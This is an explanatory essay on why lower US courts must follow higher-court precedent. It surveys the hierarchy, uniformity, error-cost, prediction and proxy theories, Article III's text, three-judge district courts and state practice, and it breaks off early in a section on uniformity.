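# Why lower courts must follow higher courts: hierarchy, uniformity, error, prediction and proxy theories

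## The duty to follow higher courts and the five reasons given for it

Vertical stare decisis (from the Latin, roughly, "to stand by what has been decided") is the duty of a court to follow the precedents of the courts above it, whether or not it agrees with them. In the United States almost nobody disputes this duty. Bradley and Grove (2025), in *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, note that even scholars who doubt whether the Supreme Court should defer to its own past decisions tend to accept that lower courts must follow them. Scholars disagree about why the duty exists. They have offered five main reasons, each of which sets a different limit on when a lower court may depart from a higher court's precedent. Most of this literature concerns the US federal courts.

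### Three tiers of courts

A federal lawsuit normally begins in a district court, where a single judge hears the evidence and applies the law. The losing side may appeal to a court of appeals, where usually three judges review whether the district court got the law right. Twelve of these appeals courts each cover a region called a circuit, and a thirteenth hears cases on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country. The Supreme Court is above all of these courts, and its nine justices choose nearly all their cases by granting certiorari, a discretionary decision to review a lower court's decision. The Constitution calls the federal courts below the Supreme Court "inferior", meaning lower in rank. Many states have the same arrangement. In Michigan, trial courts must generally follow the published decisions of both the state's Court of Appeals and its Supreme Court, according to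 the Michigan Judicial Institute's *Note on Precedential Value*.

A country could in principle put all its courts on one level, but common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, never do (Kastellec, *The Judicial Hierarchy*, 2017). A hierarchy of courts does not by itself create a duty to follow precedent. A higher court could reverse bad decisions one at a time on appeal and leave lower-court judges free to use their own judgment in the next case.

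In the federal system, the Supreme Court decides far too few cases to correct lower courts by reversing them one case at a time. Bradley and Grove count about 60 cases that the Court decided in its 2023 Term, against more than 400,000 in the lower courts over roughly the same year, or about one for every 6,700. Many of the lower-court cases raise no disputed point of law, so the ratio overstates the problem, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for case-by-case reversal to be practical. Supreme Court decisions can affect the other cases only if lower judges apply them without waiting to be reversed.

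Which higher courts a court must follow depends on the reason for the duty. A federal district judge in Texas must follow the court of appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, but not the one for the Ninth, which covers California. One explanation is that the Fifth Circuit can review her rulings; another is that it ranks above her in the structure of the courts. The two explanations usually give the same answer, but they can differ for the three-judge district court, a special trial panel whose rulings in certain cases go straight to the Supreme Court. In those cases, the court of appeals may bind the panel if the duty rests on rank, but not if it rests on the power to review. Drawing on nearly a century of federal statutes, *Vertical Stare Decisis and Three Judge District Courts* (2020) concludes that either rank or the power to review is presumptively enough to create the duty.

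### Precedents, holdings and dicta

A precedent is a past decision that later courts treat as settling a legal question. Lawyers call the binding part of the written opinion the holding and the rest dicta, but they disagree about where the line falls. According to Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, most courts count a statement as a holding only when the court needed it to reach its result. One federal court of appeals and the courts of several states use a broader definition, which includes any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case.

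Suppose a driver sues a police officer for searching her car. The court rules that the search was illegal, but that the officer owes her nothing because the law was unclear at the time. It adds that searching a boat would be illegal too. The ruling on payment decided who won, so it is a holding under both definitions. The remark about boats is dictum under both, since the case involved no boat. The ruling that the search was illegal is a holding under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, taken strictly, because the driver would have lost without it.

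Lower courts seem to worry about this less than theorists do. Bradley and Grove cite an empirical study by David Klein and Neal Devins, which found that lower courts rarely refuse to rely on a higher court's language on the ground that it is dicta.

### The rule in the United States

A court is less strictly bound by its own earlier decisions (horizontal stare decisis) than by those of the courts above it (vertical stare decisis). Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the two in a separate opinion in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) and required unanimous juries in state criminal trials. He wrote that when the Supreme Court considers overruling one of its own constitutional decisions, it should ask whether the decision is egregiously wrong, whether it has done significant harm, and whether overruling it would unduly upset people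 who relied on it. A lower court may not ask these questions about a Supreme Court precedent. In a footnote, Kavanaugh called vertical stare decisis "absolute" and said that state courts and the other federal courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent "unless and until it is overruled by this Court".

Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor and now a justice, put it just as strongly in 2013, when she called the vertical duty "an inflexible rule that admits of no exception". Bradley and Grove quote this line among several like it. Neither a law review article nor a footnote by one justice is binding, but the Court itself had already used similar language. In *Hutto v. Davis* (1982), quoted in Mariner's *Rebellious Judges* (2003), it required lower federal courts to follow its precedents "no matter how misguided the judges of those courts may think" them.

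The standard statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express, Inc.* (1989), a dispute over whether investors had to arbitrate their claims against a broker. The Court wrote that when a precedent "has direct application in a case" but "appears to rest on reasons rejected in some other line of decisions", a court of appeals "should follow the case which directly controls". The reason it gave was that overruling Supreme Court decisions is the Supreme Court's "prerogative".

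This is a demanding rule, because it covers the situation in which disobedience looks most respectable. The lower court has more on its side than its own opinion. It can point to the higher court's later decisions and say, with some justice, that the higher court no longer believes what it once wrote. It must follow the old case anyway. (By the narrow definition of a holding the passage is arguably dictum, since the Court went on to overrule the old precedent and affirm the court of appeals. The Court has since repeated it, in *Agostini v. Felton*, in 1997, and lower courts treat it as binding.)

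The words "direct application" still give judges some discretion, though. Even a judge with an absolute duty to obey a precedent may decide that it does not apply to the case in front of her. Bradley and Grove point out that the Supreme Court often writes in open-ended standards, or so narrowly that lower courts have to guess how far a decision extends.

### Why the duty needs a reason

A lower court that agrees with a precedent would reach the same result without a duty to follow it. The duty therefore makes a difference only when the court thinks the precedent is wrong. In that case, the court's view of the precedent's merits is a reason to depart from it, so obedience must be justified by a reason that does not depend on those merits. Philosophers of law call such a reason content-independent, meaning that it applies whatever the higher court decided.

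The Volokh Conspiracy's *What If Lower Court Judges Weren't Bound by Supreme Court Precedent?* (2011), a post on a law professors' blog, makes the point with a thought experiment. A new district judge has to rule on three laws, one of them a gun law, and all three are unconstitutional under 5–4 Supreme Court decisions. If precedent binds her, the cases are easy, and she strikes down all three laws whether she agrees with the five justices or the four. If each judge must instead apply the Constitution as she personally understands it, she treats those decisions as arguments to weigh and may well find the dissents more persuasive.

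*Apodaca* is a harsher example. It allowed states to convict defendants on the votes of ten or eleven of twelve jurors. By 2020, as Kavanaugh observed in *Ramos*, no justice contended that the result was correct. But until the Supreme Court overruled *Apodaca*, a Louisiana judge who shared that view still had to reject a defendant's claim that the federal Constitution required a unanimous verdict. A defender of the vertical duty has to explain why rejecting the claim was right.

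A precedent is arguably evidence about the law, so a judge who learns that five justices disagree with her ought to consider whether she has missed something. Sometimes she will change her mind and no longer think the precedent wrong. The hard case is the judge who has weighed that evidence and still disagrees.

The duty is also not inherent in being a judge. In the civil-law countries of continental Europe and Latin America, where comprehensive codes are the main source of law, lower courts have traditionally had no formal obligation to follow higher courts. Mariner tells of an Italian trial judge who heard a lecture on the American practice and protested that it would destroy his independence. She adds that judges in many of these countries "routinely flout" higher courts, which is probably too strong, since lower courts there often follow settled case law. Still, courts can have tiers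 and appeals without a strict duty to follow precedent, so the American duty needs a justification.

### Five justifications

According to the hierarchy theory, the duty comes from the Constitution. Article III places the judicial power in "one supreme Court" and in the inferior courts that Congress chooses to create, and many scholars read that ranking as requiring lower courts to accept the Supreme Court's account of federal law. If they are right, the duty applies whether or not obedience has good effects in a particular case.

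The uniformity argument holds that people in Ohio and Oregon should live under the same reading of a federal statute. The Supreme Court hears so few cases that the reading can stay the same only if lower courts follow its decisions. According to Bradley and Grove, the usual benefits of uniformity are that litigants can plan ahead and have less incentive to shop for a friendly court.

Defenders of the error-cost argument say that obeying higher courts leads to fewer or less harmful legal mistakes. A district judge works alone and under time pressure, while the nine justices of the Supreme Court deliberate together and can draw on the lower courts' opinions. A judge who follows precedent also avoids working out the same question again and may spare the parties an appeal.

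The prediction argument is that a lower court should rule as it expects the higher court would rule now, because a decision that will be reversed mostly wastes the parties' time and money. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy describes a modest version, in which a judge has one duty to get the law right and a further duty not to burden litigants with rulings that will probably be reversed. In this version, judges still use their own judgment about the law, but the prospect of reversal limits how far they can act on it.

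Under the proxy model, a name that comes from the law professor Evan Caminker, a lower court stands in for the higher court, as a deputy acts for an absent superior, and should reach the result the higher court would reach. The lower court does this by predicting that result, and its obligation to do so comes from its role as a deputy.

The first three reasons are usually associated with what scholars call the authority model, under which a higher court's existing decisions are the law for lower courts, whatever the higher court may do next. Under the prediction and proxy theories, those decisions serve more as evidence of what the higher court would do.

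Caminker's *Why Must Inferior Courts Obey Superior Court Precedents?* (1994) concludes that no single justification covers every level of the court system. Article III puts one court at the top and does not itself rank the others, so an argument from its text supports the duty to follow the Supreme Court more strongly than a district court's duty to follow its court of appeals. The uniformity argument has a similar weakness, because district judges who obey their own court of appeals will produce one law within each circuit but possibly different laws across circuits. A full defense of the duty will probably need more than one of the five reasons.

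### Three ways to depart from a precedent

Judges decline to follow higher courts for different reasons. Ashutosh Bhagwat, another law professor, distinguished three kinds of departure in *Separate but Equal?* (2000).

The plainest reason a judge gives for not following a higher court is that it got the law wrong. Mariner gives the example of an Alabama judge who refused to strike down a school prayer law in 1983 because his own study of the historical documents had convinced him that the Supreme Court "has erred in its reading of history". A higher court reversed him.

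A lower-court judge may also predict how the judges above will vote. Suppose four justices have written that a precedent should be overruled, and a new appointee who seems to agree with them has just replaced one of its defenders. The lower judge counts five votes against the precedent and declines to follow it. Lawyers call this anticipatory overruling. Several courts of appeals came close to it after a splintered 2019 decision about a cross on public land. *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026) recounts that they added up the justices who had rejected an older church-and-state test, called *Lemon*, across separate opinions, and declared that the test no longer applied to public displays or even to any case. The Court did not announce that it had abandoned the test until 2022. Counting votes already cast is not quite forecasting, but the count seems to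 matter only if those justices would vote the same way again.

Bhagwat's remaining category is a finding that later decisions have undermined the precedent. The court of appeals in *Rodriguez de Quijas* reasoned this way when it concluded that newer rulings on arbitration had reduced a 1953 precedent to "obsolescence". A judge can make this finding from the published decisions alone, without deciding whether the old case was right or knowing who now sits on the higher court. It therefore seems more like ordinary legal reasoning than the other two categories, but it is the departure that the Supreme Court expressly forbade when it reviewed *Rodriguez de Quijas*.

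The Supreme Court allows none of these three departures. *Hutto* rules out disagreement on the merits, and according to *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts*, the Court has repeatedly told lower courts since 1989 not to predict its future rulings. Bhagwat's categories are therefore useful for testing which departures each of the five theories forbids, and whether it forbids them at every level of court. All five provide some argument against the Alabama judge. It is much harder to object to the judge who counts five votes under the prediction theory, because she appears to be following it exactly.

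## Hierarchy: arguments from constitutional text, structure and history

Under the hierarchy theory, the judge who counts five votes against a precedent has made a simple mistake. She ranks below the Supreme Court, the Court has not overruled the precedent, and her guess about its members' future votes gives her no power to act for them. Defenders of the theory find this ranking in Article III's words "one supreme Court" and "such inferior Courts". Article III does not mention precedent. To get from its words to a duty to follow the Supreme Court's decisions, a defender needs four claims:

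1. The Constitution calls one federal court "supreme" and the others "inferior".
2. These words make the other courts subordinate to the Supreme Court, and do not merely mark them as smaller or less important.
3. Subordination puts obligations on lower-court judges, as well as limiting how Congress may arrange the courts.
4. One of those obligations is to apply the Supreme Court's past rulings in new cases, and not only to carry out its judgment when it reverses them.

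Anyone can check the wording. Scholars have disputed everything after it.

The duty is inferred, but that alone does not count against it. *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court Defying*, a law review article on the Supreme Court's essential functions, points out that the Court has long drawn conclusions from the Constitution's structure as well as its text. It did so in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), when it claimed the power to review acts of Congress, and in 1816, when it asserted authority over state courts' rulings on federal law.

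### What "supreme" and "inferior" meant

"Inferior" can mean subordinate, but it can also just mean lesser. Barrett (2006), in *The Supervisory Power of the Supreme Court*, looked the word up in Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary and found both senses. She gives two modern examples. An associate professor ranks below a full professor but does not take orders from one. A lieutenant ranks below a colonel and does. Lower courts could be like either. (Barrett was asking whether the Supreme Court may write procedural rules for lower courts, but the answer to that also depends on whether Article III makes them its subordinates.)

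David Engdahl, a law professor, argues in his essay for the Heritage Foundation's *Inferior Courts* that the word "inferior" in the Constitution gives the Supreme Court no authority over lower courts. He says founding-era lawyers normally used "supreme" and "inferior" to describe how much territory or subject matter a court covered, not its place in a chain of appeals. On this reading, an inferior court is simply one with a narrower reach. Virginia had four "supreme" courts at once, which would be odd if the word meant the one court at the top. The Virginia Plan, the first proposal before the Constitutional Convention of 1787, likewise called for "one or more supreme tribunals".

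Calabresi and Lawson, in *Equity and Hierarchy* (1992), reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same facts. The delegates replaced "one or more supreme tribunals" with a single supreme court on the same day that they chose a single president over a plural executive. To Calabresi and Lawson, this looks like a decision to put one body at the head of the judiciary. They also compare other uses of "supreme" and "inferior" in the Constitution, which makes federal law "supreme" over state law and calls subordinate officials "inferior Officers". Article I gives Congress the power to create tribunals "inferior to the supreme Court", which sounds like a relation between courts. Article III vests the judicial power in the Supreme Court "and" the inferior courts, and they think "or" would have made it easier to argue that all federal courts are equals.

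Some of these clues are weaker than they look. On Engdahl's account, the delegates who cut the number of supreme courts to one wanted as few federal courts as possible. They went on to strike out the inferior courts, and James Madison then persuaded the Convention to let Congress create them. The delegates' votes are therefore better evidence of how many courts they wanted than of which courts should obey which. Barrett concluded that the Constitution's other uses of "supreme" and "inferior" do not settle what the words mean. The phrase "inferior to" is probably the best textual clue, but it also fits Engdahl's reading, in which an inferior court is a lesser one.

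Other scholars have looked beyond the text. Caminker's 1994 article, the standard treatment of the question, draws on dictionaries of the period, evidence of how Article III was drafted, and records from the federal convention and several state conventions, according to Georgetown Law's research bibliography, *Related Citations*. The law professor James Pfander argues that "supreme" referred to both a wider jurisdiction and a relationship of control. Barrett describes Pfander as relying on a historical connection between courts called supreme and the power to issue writs supervising other tribunals. Scotland also provided a precedent for a pyramid, with one supreme court above an array of inferior courts, so Virginia's four supreme courts were not the only model the delegates could have had in mind.

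Most scholars who have written on the question think the Constitution creates a hierarchy of courts. Bradley and Grove list Amar, Barrett, Calabresi, Lawson and Pfander among them and cite only Engdahl for the contrary view, although Bhagwat also thinks the Constitution's wording more likely refers to jurisdiction than to subordination. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution has published both views. Engdahl wrote in his essay that Congress could choose whether to arrange the courts in a pyramid, while the newer *Essay No. 120* describes the inferior courts as subordinate to the Supreme Court.

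The majority seems to be right about at least one kind of subordination. Article III gives the Supreme Court appellate jurisdiction, the power to review other courts' judgments, although Congress may make exceptions. Courts whose judgments the Supreme Court can reverse are subordinate to it in that sense. It is much less clear that this kind of subordination is enough to create a duty to follow precedent.

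### From reversal to precedent

If the Supreme Court reverses an Ohio judge who upheld a police search, she must carry out its judgment. An Oregon judge who later hears a case with the same facts has received no such order. The Court may eventually reverse him too, but that alone does not make it wrong for him to decide the case as he thinks right.

Barrett writes that the Court's supremacy might limit Congress, for example by preventing it from removing all of the Court's power to review lower courts. It might also give the Court powers of its own over lower courts, or oblige their judges to behave in a certain way. Most of the scholarship she surveyed was about limits on Congress, but a duty to follow precedent requires an obligation on judges. Caminker argues that judges have such an obligation. As Barrett reads him, it comes from the Constitution itself and would apparently exist even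 if the Supreme Court had never asked anyone to follow its decisions.

The early federal courts look only weakly hierarchical. Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, as Engdahl describes it, the Supreme Court could not review civil cases that had begun in a district court, and it could review criminal cases only through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging imprisonment. Most other civil cases could reach it only if they involved more than a sum that very few Americans could hope to earn in a year. Most federal litigation began and ended in the circuit courts, which were then mainly trial courts. Madison had asked for this at the Convention, when he argued for inferior tribunals with "final jurisdiction in many cases". James Wilson, one of the first justices, disliked the result and said in his law lectures that the judiciary should "resemble a pyramid". Congress moved toward his view in piecemeal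 reforms after 1802.

This history is good evidence that the Constitution allows Congress to restrict appeals. It is weaker evidence about precedent, because a judge whose rulings nobody can review might still feel bound to follow the Supreme Court. Two details support Engdahl's argument. Official publication of the Supreme Court's opinions began only in 1817, and it is hard to imagine a strict duty to follow opinions that many judges could not easily read. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 53* also recounts that John Rutledge, a delegate from South Carolina, opposed creating any lower federal courts and argued that a right of appeal to the national supreme court would be enough to secure uniform judgments. At least in that passage, Rutledge expected uniformity to come from appeals and did not mention precedent.

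Grove (2009), in *The Structural Case for Vertical Maximalism*, bases the duty to follow precedent more directly on the Supreme Court's rank. She argues that the Court's "supreme" role is to declare what federal law is, and that lower courts then apply it. If so, a lower court that ignores the Court's declarations denies its supremacy, whether or not anyone appeals. Grove concludes that the Court should therefore write broad opinions, because narrow ones leave lower courts to declare the law themselves.

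Her argument depends on whether judicial power includes announcing rules for everyone or only deciding disputes between parties. If it includes announcing rules, the duty to follow them is easy to explain. Otherwise, the Court's reasoning in one dispute has no obvious authority over the next. Lawson takes the narrower view in *The Constitutional Case Against Precedent* (1994). He thinks the power to decide a case includes the power to decide it finally, so the parties and the president must accept even a mistaken judgment. He does not think this finality extends to other cases.

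The execution of Robert Alton Harris in California in 1992 raised the same difficulty in practice. Lower-court judges stayed it several times, the last time while Harris was strapped into his seat in the gas chamber. The Supreme Court lifted that stay and ordered that no federal court issue another without its permission. Calabresi and Lawson generally sided with the Court in the Harris litigation, but they concluded that it had no authority to give this order, and that a lower court with a new claim from Harris could lawfully have ignored it. They emphasize that the judiciary is not run like an army, because lower-court judges share the judicial power, have life tenure, do not owe their jobs to the justices, and have full power to decide a case until a higher court reverses them.

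Yet Calabresi and Lawson also think that the Supreme Court's precedents bind these judges. In their view, then, the Court may control future cases by writing an opinion but not by issuing an order. These positions are consistent, because a precedent normally comes out of a real dispute, after full argument, and the lower court still decides whether it applies. But a precedent does direct judges in cases that are not before the Supreme Court, and Calabresi and Lawson base that authority on little more than the "hierarchical structure" of Article III. Their essay offers little to persuade someone who accepts the hierarchy but doubts that it extends to precedent.

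### Equal judges and the oath

The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar has emphasized how much the Constitution treats lower-court judges as the equals of Supreme Court justices. Both hold office during good behavior, have protected salaries, and exercise the same judicial power. If they are equals, it is hard to see why lower-court judges should defer to the justices.

Calabresi and Lawson reply that the equality is incomplete. The Constitution requires a Supreme Court but no other federal court, and it guarantees a set of cases only to the Supreme Court. They add that lower-court judges are less independent in practice, since home-state senators often help choose them and some hope for promotion. They also note that Amar never claimed complete equality. In any case, equal tenure does not imply equal authority, since a judge with life tenure has a duty to follow a statute even though she cannot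 lose her job for ignoring it.

A more radical objection starts from the judge's oath. Article VI requires every federal and state judge to swear to support "this Constitution". A judge who is convinced that the Constitution requires one result, but orders another because five justices disagree with her, seems to break that oath. Michael Stokes Paulsen is the scholar most closely associated with this argument. Michael Morley, in *Vertical Stare Decisis and Three Judge District Courts*, cites him as one of the few who deny that lower courts must treat higher-court precedent as binding. The independent-minded district judge imagined on The Volokh Conspiracy would be acting on roughly this view.

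Gary Lawson, Calabresi's co-author, has worked out the underlying logic in most detail. In *Marbury*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a court must disregard a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, because the Constitution is the higher law. Lawson argues that a court must also disregard a judicial decision that conflicts with the Constitution, since a court opinion can hardly have more authority than an act of Congress. Lawson (2007) adds in *Mostly Unconstitutional* that the Supremacy Clause, which lists the highest sources of American law, names the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not Supreme Court decisions.

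Lawson is the best-known constitutional critic of precedent, but in the essay with Calabresi he accepts that lower courts must follow higher ones, even when they think a precedent is wrong. Both articles are about whether courts should follow decisions from their own level, and both set the vertical question aside.

His position is consistent if Article III itself contains the vertical duty, because a judge who follows a mistaken precedent is then obeying the Constitution and keeping her oath. On Lawson's own account, a president must enforce a court's judgment against the parties even if the president correctly believes that the court made a mistake, so the Constitution can require an official to act on someone else's error. The oath objection is not an independent reason to reject the vertical duty, because a judge cannot know what her oath requires until she knows whether Article III includes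 that duty.

If Article III does not include it, however, the objection is also a serious problem for most of the other justifications. Lawson gives little weight to arguments from stability, predictability and judicial economy. He thinks they show, at most, what a well-designed constitution would say about precedent, whereas a judge swears to support the actual one. He later softened this view a little and now allows a court to rely on a precedent when it is the best available evidence of the right answer. That exception would not allow a judge to follow a precedent that she has considered as evidence and still thinks is wrong.

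### Rank or the power to review

Under the structural theory, the duty rests on rank, so a court must presumptively follow every court above it in the judicial system. Under the appellate-jurisdiction theory, the duty rests on the power to review, so a court must follow only the courts that could review its decision in the case at hand.

The text of Article III cannot settle the question for courts below the Supreme Court, and Morley notes that no federal statute has ever specified which precedents a trial court must follow. The answer therefore has to come from how Congress arranged the courts.

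Three-judge district courts are the main test of these theories, because appeals from their rulings usually skip the court of appeals and go directly to the Supreme Court. These panels hear challenges to the boundaries of congressional and state legislative districts, along with some campaign-finance and voting-rights cases. Suppose voters challenge a Texas election map before such a panel. The Fifth Circuit has held that a certain kind of statistical evidence cannot prove discrimination. All three judges think this is wrong, and the Supreme Court has never addressed it. Under the structural theory, the judges must follow that holding, because they sit as a district court within the Fifth Circuit. Under the appellate-jurisdiction theory, they may treat it as advice, because the Fifth Circuit will not hear the appeal.

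Three-judge district courts have disagreed about whether they must follow their court of appeals. A panel in Washington State declared in 1967 that only the Supreme Court's decisions bound it. A panel in Texas held in 1976 that it had to follow its court of appeals, reasoning that Congress had created such panels to take power away from single judges, not to raise the panels' status. Joshua Douglas and Michael Solimine defended the Washington panel's position in a 2019 article, and Morley wrote partly in reply to them.

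Morley's best argument is that judges often could not have applied the appellate-jurisdiction theory. Under several older statutes, the court that would hear the appeal depended on how the trial court ruled, or on what the parties did afterward. A judge would have needed to know the outcome to find out which precedents governed it. The problem partly remains, because courts of appeals can still review many of the rulings that three-judge courts make along the way. A three-judge court might then have to follow the Fifth Circuit on one issue in a case and be free to ignore it on a closely related one.

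He also argues that Congress created these panels to prevent a lone and possibly eccentric judge from blocking a law, and that freeing them from circuit precedent would work against that purpose. This argument seems less decisive, since a panel of three already guards against one eccentric judge.

It matters which precedents the panel applies, even though the Supreme Court will hear the appeal. The Court can affirm summarily, without full consideration, and a summary affirmance does little to settle the law. The panel's ruling can also have large effects before the Court decides the appeal. In 2019, a three-judge court struck down Ohio's entire congressional map as a partisan gerrymander, shortly before the Supreme Court held that federal courts may not decide partisan gerrymandering claims.

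Morley concludes that either rank or the power to review is presumptively enough to create the duty to follow a higher court. Under that view, Congress is free to remove the duty. His survey of statutes is good evidence that Congress never organized the courts around the appellate-jurisdiction theory. It does not show that the Constitution requires district courts to follow courts of appeals, and Morley does not claim that it does.

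### If Congress takes away Supreme Court review

The disagreement has much larger consequences at the top of the system. Article III lets Congress make exceptions to the Supreme Court's appellate jurisdiction, though scholars disagree about how far this power goes. Suppose Congress uses it to stop the Court from hearing any case about prayer in public schools, but lets the lower federal courts keep hearing such cases. Members of Congress have proposed bills of roughly this kind.

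Under the appellate-jurisdiction theory, the Supreme Court's decisions on school prayer would stop binding the lower federal courts. The Alabama judge who rejected those decisions in 1983 would still have to follow his own court of appeals, but that court could adopt his reading of history, and no higher court could reverse it. Each circuit might end up with its own constitutional law of school prayer.

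Under the structural theory, a higher court's old decisions would still bind everyone after Congress removed its power to review certain cases. Caminker takes this position about the Supreme Court, and so do Calabresi and Lawson, who call the rule a vital limit on Congress's power to disrupt the hierarchy. They cite Amar and Engdahl as taking the other side. Amar thinks lower-court judges come closest to parity with the justices in the cases that Congress has excepted from Supreme Court review. Engdahl regards laws that create such exceptions as a legitimate way to flatten the hierarchy, provided that some federal court can still hear the excepted cases.

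Both answers are awkward. If the old precedents still bind, the Supreme Court would have no ordinary way to overrule or refine them, because it would receive no more school-prayer cases. It would still rank above the lower courts but would have lost its main means of exercising that rank, and lower courts might have to follow decisions that every sitting justice had come to reject.

The appellate-jurisdiction theory has a worse problem. Morley points out that some district court rulings are unappealable, even today. Taken literally, the theory implies that no court's precedent binds a judge making such a ruling. It also implies that federal judges in the early republic could disregard the Supreme Court in most criminal trials, including capital ones. A defender could accept these results, but they count heavily against the theory. If lower courts have a duty to follow higher courts at all,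 it probably does not depend entirely on who can hear the appeal.

### The argument from long practice

A defender of the vertical duty who is unsure about Article III can rely on history since the founding. Bradley and Grove, citing Ryan Williams's 2022 article *Lower Court Originalism*, argue that long-standing practice supports a hierarchical judiciary even if the Constitution did not originally require one. Such arguments rest on the idea that settled practice can fix the meaning of unclear constitutional text. Scholars associate one version of this idea with Madison and call it liquidation.

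This avoids the dispute over eighteenth-century vocabulary. It also fits the courts' history, because the hierarchy has become steeper over time. Calabresi and Lawson mention that Congress ended circuit riding, in which the justices traveled the country to sit in lower courts, and gave the Supreme Court almost complete control over which cases it hears.

But practice is a less secure foundation than text. If Engdahl is right about the first decades, the practice began after the Constitution was adopted, and Congress created much of it through ordinary statutes that it could repeal. The argument also gives lower courts a reason to continue the practice without showing that the practice is good. A defender would have to show that by appealing to uniformity or one of the other practical reasons.

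### State courts

The argument from Article III is hard to apply to state courts. Congress did not create them, so they do not seem to be among the "inferior Courts" in Article III, and the Supreme Court has said repeatedly that it has no supervisory power over them. Yet Curtis (2023), in *State Court Structure and Precedent*, reports that every state to address the question accepts the Supreme Court's decisions on federal law as binding. The appellate-jurisdiction theory explains this better, because the Supreme Court can review state courts' rulings on federal questions.

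Whether state courts must follow lower federal courts is a harder question. Lower federal courts have a place in the federal hierarchy but do not ordinarily hear appeals from state courts. Most state courts do not think they have to follow them, although a few do, and two federal courts of appeals have declared their own decisions binding on state courts. Frost (2015), in *Inferiority Complex*, finds that the Constitution's text and structure "send mixed messages" about the relationship.

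States can decide whether their own lower courts must follow higher ones. Curtis surveyed all fifty and found that 48 require lower courts to follow the state's highest court. South Dakota seems never to have settled the question. In Kansas, the intermediate court of appeals must follow the state supreme court unless there is "some indication" that the supreme court is departing from its earlier position. The court of appeals had been using this rule since at least 1981, and the Kansas Supreme Court endorsed it in 2016. Kansas has a hierarchy of courts like any other state's, so a legal system can have a hierarchy without giving lower courts an absolute duty to follow higher ones.

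Judges in two other states drew opposite conclusions from the way appeals work. In California, an appellate panel of a trial court refused to follow a higher court's decision because it thought the decision was wrong. The California Supreme Court held in 1962 that the panel had exceeded its powers. The court warned of "chaos" if such panels could disregard higher courts' decisions, and stressed that higher courts had very little opportunity to review the panels' rulings.

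In 1998, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects a right to abortion. After the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, an abortion clinic relied on the 1998 decision to challenge the state's new ban. The trial judge declined to apply that decision. She pointed out that the state supreme court would have to review her ruling in any event, and she ruled as she thought that court would. The state supreme court never reviewed her ruling, because the clinic dropped its appeal.

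Curtis contrasts these cases, but they all fit the rule that the less a higher court can review, the more important it is that lower courts follow its precedents. This is nearly the reverse of the appellate-jurisdiction theory, under which a court that cannot review a decision cannot bind the judge who makes it. It is not really a theory of rank either, because it treats precedent as a substitute for appeals. The Mississippi case also shows a problem with excusing a departure from precedent because a higher court can review it later. The parties decide whether to appeal, even when the higher court must hear any appeal they bring.

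### Why ability does not matter

If rank is the source of the duty, a lower-court judge must follow higher courts even when she is better at law than the judges above her. In 1999, the Nebraska Court of Appeals rebuked a trial judge named Murphy for disregarding its precedents. In the opinion, which Curtis quotes, the appeals judges said they claimed no greater intellect or wisdom than Murphy, only a higher office. A New York trial court made the same point in 2015, in a case about whether two chimpanzees could challenge their confinement. It wrote that a higher court commands a lower one "not because it is wiser or better but because it is institutionally higher".

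A district judge who practiced patent law for twenty years before joining the bench may have read everything relevant to a Supreme Court patent decision and be able to show that it rests on a mistake about the statute. The justices may have spent much less time on the question and had less experience with it. She must still follow the decision, even if she was right in every earlier disagreement. Her record is evidence of her ability, but her duty to obey does not depend on ability, so it would be no greater if she were incompetent.

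The theory leaves a lower-court judge some freedom. She may decide that the precedent does not cover the facts in front of her, and she may use her own judgment where no higher court has ruled. She may also say that the precedent is wrong. In 1974, the Florida Supreme Court told the state's intermediate courts that reach this conclusion to explain why the precedent should be overruled, follow it anyway, and certify the case for review.

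## Uniformity: the value of one law and the value of disagreement

The uniformity argument justifies lower courts' obedience by its consequences, so it will not persuade anyone who sees little harm in courts reading the same federal statute differently.

### What uniformity is good for

The Hruska Commission, which Congress created in 1972 to study the federal appeals courts, objected that citizens received unequal treatment "solely because of differences in geography". In 1990 the Federal Courts Study Committee listed what could make a circuit split, a disagreement between courts of appeals about federal law, "intolerable". A split might impose costs on businesses active in several circuits, encourage forum shopping, give people benefits in one circuit that another denied, or lead federal agencies to ignore court rulings so that they could run a single national program. Frost (2008), in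 *Overvaluing Uniformity*, recounts both reports and adds Caminker's worry that if federal law differs between circuits, the public may conclude that some judges are unprincipled or incompetent, or that legal reasoning does not produce definite answers.

Equal treatment, planning, less forum shopping and the courts' reputation are separate goods, and a legal system can have one without another. If two regions have different but stable rules, the law treats people unequally, but everyone can still plan. If the Supreme Court announces a clear national rule and reverses itself a few years later, the law is the same nationwide before and after the reversal, but anyone who relied on the first ruling has made plans that no longer fit the law.

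The Supreme Court cannot secure these benefits just by reviewing cases. Frost reports that about 70% of its docket already went to questions on which lower courts had disagreed. At that rate, the 60 or so cases it hears each year would settle about 42 disagreements, and only if other courts then followed its decisions.

Even if every lower court obeyed the courts above it, federal law would be uniform only on questions the Supreme Court has settled, because the courts of appeals need not follow one another on the rest. Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, collected more than 1,300 appeals court decisions on issues that were new to the circuit deciding them and found splits on 35% of the issues.

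### One departure and two regions

Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain. Before 2006, the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, held that the retaliation had to be related to the job. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, did not require this. The Supreme Court had not yet settled the question. Suppose it had adopted the Fifth Circuit's narrower reading in 2000, and the Ninth Circuit thought this was a mistake.

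A trucking company has depots in California and Texas. A driver at each depot complains of discrimination, and each manager retaliates by making a false police report about the driver. If the Ninth and Fifth Circuits both follow the precedent, both drivers lose. If the Ninth Circuit departs from it, the California driver might recover $50,000 while the Texas driver gets nothing for the same conduct by the same company.

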